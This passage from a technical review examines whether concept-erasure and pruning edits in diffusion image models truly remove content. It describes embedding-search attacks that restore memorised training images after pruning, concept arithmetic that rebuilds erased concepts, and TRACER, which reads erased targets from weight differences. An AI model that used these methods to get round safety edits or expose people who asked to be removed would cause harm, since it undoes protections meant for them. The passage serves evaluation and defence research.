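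However, the search for these weights uses prompts that name the concept, so it finds the weights that matter for those prompts. Suppose two hidden units can each trigger an artist's brushwork, but the artist's name activates only the first. The score will identify the first unit, and once that unit is pruned, the model will pass every test that uses the name. But an embedding that activates the second unit will still produce the brushwork.

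Researchers have tested a closely related form of pruning much more rigorously on memorised images, which are training pictures that diffusion models can reproduce almost exactly. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) reports that pruning stops this reproduction, and that attempts to extract training images from the pruned models failed. It also finds that different sets of memorised prompts identify largely the same neurons, and infers from this overlap that memorisation occupies a compact part of the network.

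Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding DoRI*, challenged that conclusion by searching over text embeddings. They started from the embedding of the memorised prompt and adjusted it by gradient descent until the pruned model reproduced the training picture. They tested two pruning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4: Wanda, which uses the same importance score as ConceptPrune, and NeMo, which removes neurons in cross-attention. The table shows the share of pictures that a model copied closely in at least one of ten attempts.

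| Model and pictures | Original prompt | Embedding found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned, memorised pictures | 98% | – |
| Pruned with NeMo, memorised pictures | 20% | 99% |
| Pruned with Wanda, memorised pictures | 0% | 72% |
| Ordinary training pictures | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row is a control that most recovery tests lack. This test needed it more than most because an embedding of a whole prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, over three times as many as the latent of a picture, so it could in principle contain the picture. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore stopped every search after 50 steps. Making the model reliably reproduce an arbitrary picture takes more than 500 steps, whereas a single step brought back 73 per cent of the memorised pictures after NeMo. With the head-start measure proposed earlier for retraining, 50 steps against 500 would give $R = 0.9$,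 so most of what returned must have been in the pruned model's weights.

They also found that embeddings far apart could trigger the same picture while producing different activations, and that the two pruning methods chose inconsistent weights for the same picture. These findings are evidence against the idea that a picture is stored in one small region that a developer can cut out. Wanda's lower rate may mean that it removed something, or only that its copies were harder to reach in 50 steps.

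The result doesn't transfer directly to concepts. Kowalczuk and colleagues stress that preventing a model from copying one photograph of a car is a different task from preventing it from generating any car. The gradient-based prompt search that recovers many erased concepts also failed to recover the memorised pictures they studied. Still, the result suggests caution about ConceptPrune, whose robustness claims would be more convincing after a search over whole embeddings with a similar control.

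Kowalczuk and colleagues propose fine-tuning all the weights rather than trying to locate the ones that store a memorised image. They repeatedly search for embeddings that make the model reproduce the image and train the model against them. They report that this removes memorised images, but, as is usual with adversarial training, the evidence covers only the attacks they tested.

### Leaving the concept out of training

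A model that was never trained on a concept has no old features to restore and no block to detach. Filtering the training data is therefore the most direct way to remove a concept, but in the best-known attempt, Stable Diffusion 2.0, detections of exposed body parts fell by only about half.

Feature blocking does far better on the same kind of test. Cassano and colleagues counted 9 detections with SAEmnesia and 18 with SAeUron, compared with 743 for the unedited version 1.4 in their setup. On ordinary prompts, blocking features while leaving every weight intact works better than trying to keep the content out of the training data. The order may well reverse when users have the weights, because they can detach the SAEmnesia block and recover the unedited model.

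Filters fail partly because they miss some unwanted images. If a collection of 2 billion images contains 20 million unwanted ones and a classifier catches 99 per cent of them, the model still trains on 200,000, which is plenty to learn from. A stricter classifier would catch more but also discard more harmless images, and the model would get worse at drawing related things.

Filtering the training data also suits some targets better than others. A developer can screen for a broad category before training, but an artist who objects afterwards would have to wait for the next model. At the 150,000 GPU-hours reported for Stable Diffusion 2.0, retraining would occupy 1,000 GPUs for more than six days. That is too much computation for one artist's request, but perhaps not for thousands of requests together. Cassano and colleagues suggest that retraining on curated data would be more practical and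 principled than blocking if a developer had to erase a very large part of what a model has learned, as might happen with 20,000 or more concepts.

The choice of training data matters, at least for copying. According to Kowalczuk and colleagues, recent generators memorise fewer pictures because they are trained on more carefully curated collections with fewer duplicates. One consequence is that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the only model with a large public list of memorised prompts, so nobody can yet repeat their experiment properly on a newer one.

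Keeping a concept out of the training data can't keep it out of the model permanently either. It only means that anyone with the weights who wants to add the concept must supply the images for fine-tuning.

### Concepts assembled from parts

Even a perfect filter, or a perfect deletion of features, would run into a further limit. A model may be able to assemble the missing concept from parts that it needs for other purposes. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can picture a zebra, and the mathematics of guidance gives a diffusion model a way to do something similar. If two descriptions $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent given the picture, the score splits into

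$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c_1, c_2) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(c_1 \mid x) + \nabla_x \log p(c_2 \mid x).$$

Each of the last two terms corresponds to a guidance bracket. A sampler can add the brackets for "horse" and "striped" to steer towards pictures that fit both, even if the model has no working response to the word "zebra". It can also subtract a bracket to steer away from something.

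*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists concept arithmetic, a technique by Petsiuk and Saenko, among the known ways to recover erased concepts during generation. The technique combines the model's responses to concepts that the edit left intact to substitute for the erased one. A successful recovery is weak evidence about whether the edit removed the concept, because the same combination might work equally well on a model that had never learned it.

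The equation works only if the image term gives striped horses some probability and the network makes sensible predictions for latents unlike any in its training. Even then, the result may be a horse with painted stripes instead of a zebra. In experiments by Pham and colleagues with missing digits and unfamiliar film characters, textual inversion worked much worse for things absent from the models' training data, which suggests that assembly is often poor. DoRI's control supports this only partly, because a longer search did reproduce pictures that the model had not memorised. Specific concepts are probably harder to assemble. A generic zebra needs only a few common parts, while a particular person's face needs exact proportions that no list of other concepts supplies.

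When the target is a combination of concepts, the model has to keep the individual concepts. Kim and colleagues tested the erasure of combinations such as dogs in a cartoon style, after which the model should still draw cartoon flowers and dogs in other styles. The table gives the results for four methods.

| Method | Combination not recognised | Same style, other objects | Same object, other styles | Unrelated combinations |
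|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91.4% | 4.9% | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| SalUn | 42.2% | 62.5% | 70.9% | 87.3% |
| SAeUron | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% |
| SAEParate | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 98.8% |

ESD gets rid of cartoon dogs by getting rid of most cartoons and most dogs. SAEParate keeps both and blocks only the combination, which is what a developer would want, though it had an advantage because its training used labelled examples of these combinations. But a model that can draw both dogs and cartoons has everything it needs to draw a cartoon dog, so the better a method does on this test, the less it can have removed in the strict sense.

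Many of the pictures that worry people are combinations of this kind. A fake photograph of a politician at an event that never happened combines a face and a setting, each of which may be legitimate alone. Deleting features cannot remove the combination without removing one of its parts, so the developer must either lose a part or rely on a block.

Researchers could use UnlearnCanvas to test directly whether a generator can combine an object and a style it has only learned separately. They could fine-tune the generator on every combination of object and style except one, then prompt it for the missing one. If it drew that combination well, recovering the same combination from an erased model would not be evidence that the erasure had failed. The generator would also have to lack the combination before fine-tuning, which is harder to ensure.

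### An edit can reveal its target

Changing the weights can also reveal which concepts the developer erased, whether or not those concepts survive. Deng and colleagues show that someone who has both the original and the edited weights can often identify the erased concepts. Developers may want to keep that list private, for example if it includes people who asked for their likeness to be removed.

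The two-dimensional example shows why the list leaks. The original matrix was the identity and the full edit was $W''$, so the change is

$$\Delta W = W'' - W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W^{\top}\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second matrix shows which inputs the edit treats differently, and here it identifies the erased concept, $c = (1,0)$. One can score any candidate concept by the share of the change that lies along its embedding. The erased concept scores 1, the related concept $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ scores 0.36, and the substitute $(0,1)$ scores 0. If the edit also protects $r$, as $W'''$ did, the erased concept still scores highest but by a smaller margin, with 0.64 against 0.36 for the substitute and 0 for $r$.

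TRACER, Deng and colleagues' method, applies this idea to every matrix that changed. It groups matrices that receive the same kind of input, adds up their footprints, and reduces the weight of directions that all words share. It then repeatedly selects the word that explains most of the remaining footprint, and stops when no word stands out. The number of words selected is an estimate of how many concepts the developer erased. The method takes seconds and generates no pictures.

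On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER identified the exact set of erased objects in every test for UCE, with up to 20 concepts, and for MACE, with up to ten. Its lowest rate for any method was 94 per cent, for ESD with five concepts and ConceptPrune with ten. Even with AdvUnlearn and STEREO, it identified the targets every time. For ConceptPrune with five concepts, Deng and colleagues report that TRACER found the exact set in every case but the right number of concepts in only 98 per cent of cases, which can't both be true of the same models.

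Looking at the pictures is much less effective. Deng and colleagues also compared images from the original and edited models for each of 1,000 candidate names. Even when they knew that ESD had erased five concepts, this comparison found only 16.2 per cent of them, probably in part because erasing a concept also damages images of other concepts.

TRACER needs the original weights and a list of candidates that includes the erased concept. The original weights are available for any edit of a public model such as Stable Diffusion. A user who has the original doesn't need to recover the concept from the edited model, but comparing the two could reveal whom the developer was trying to protect. Filtering the data before training avoids this leak because there is no earlier version to compare. A sparse-feature block leaves the weights unchanged, so TRACER would find no difference. But if the developer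 publishes the block with the model, anyone can see which features it suppresses and what they respond to.
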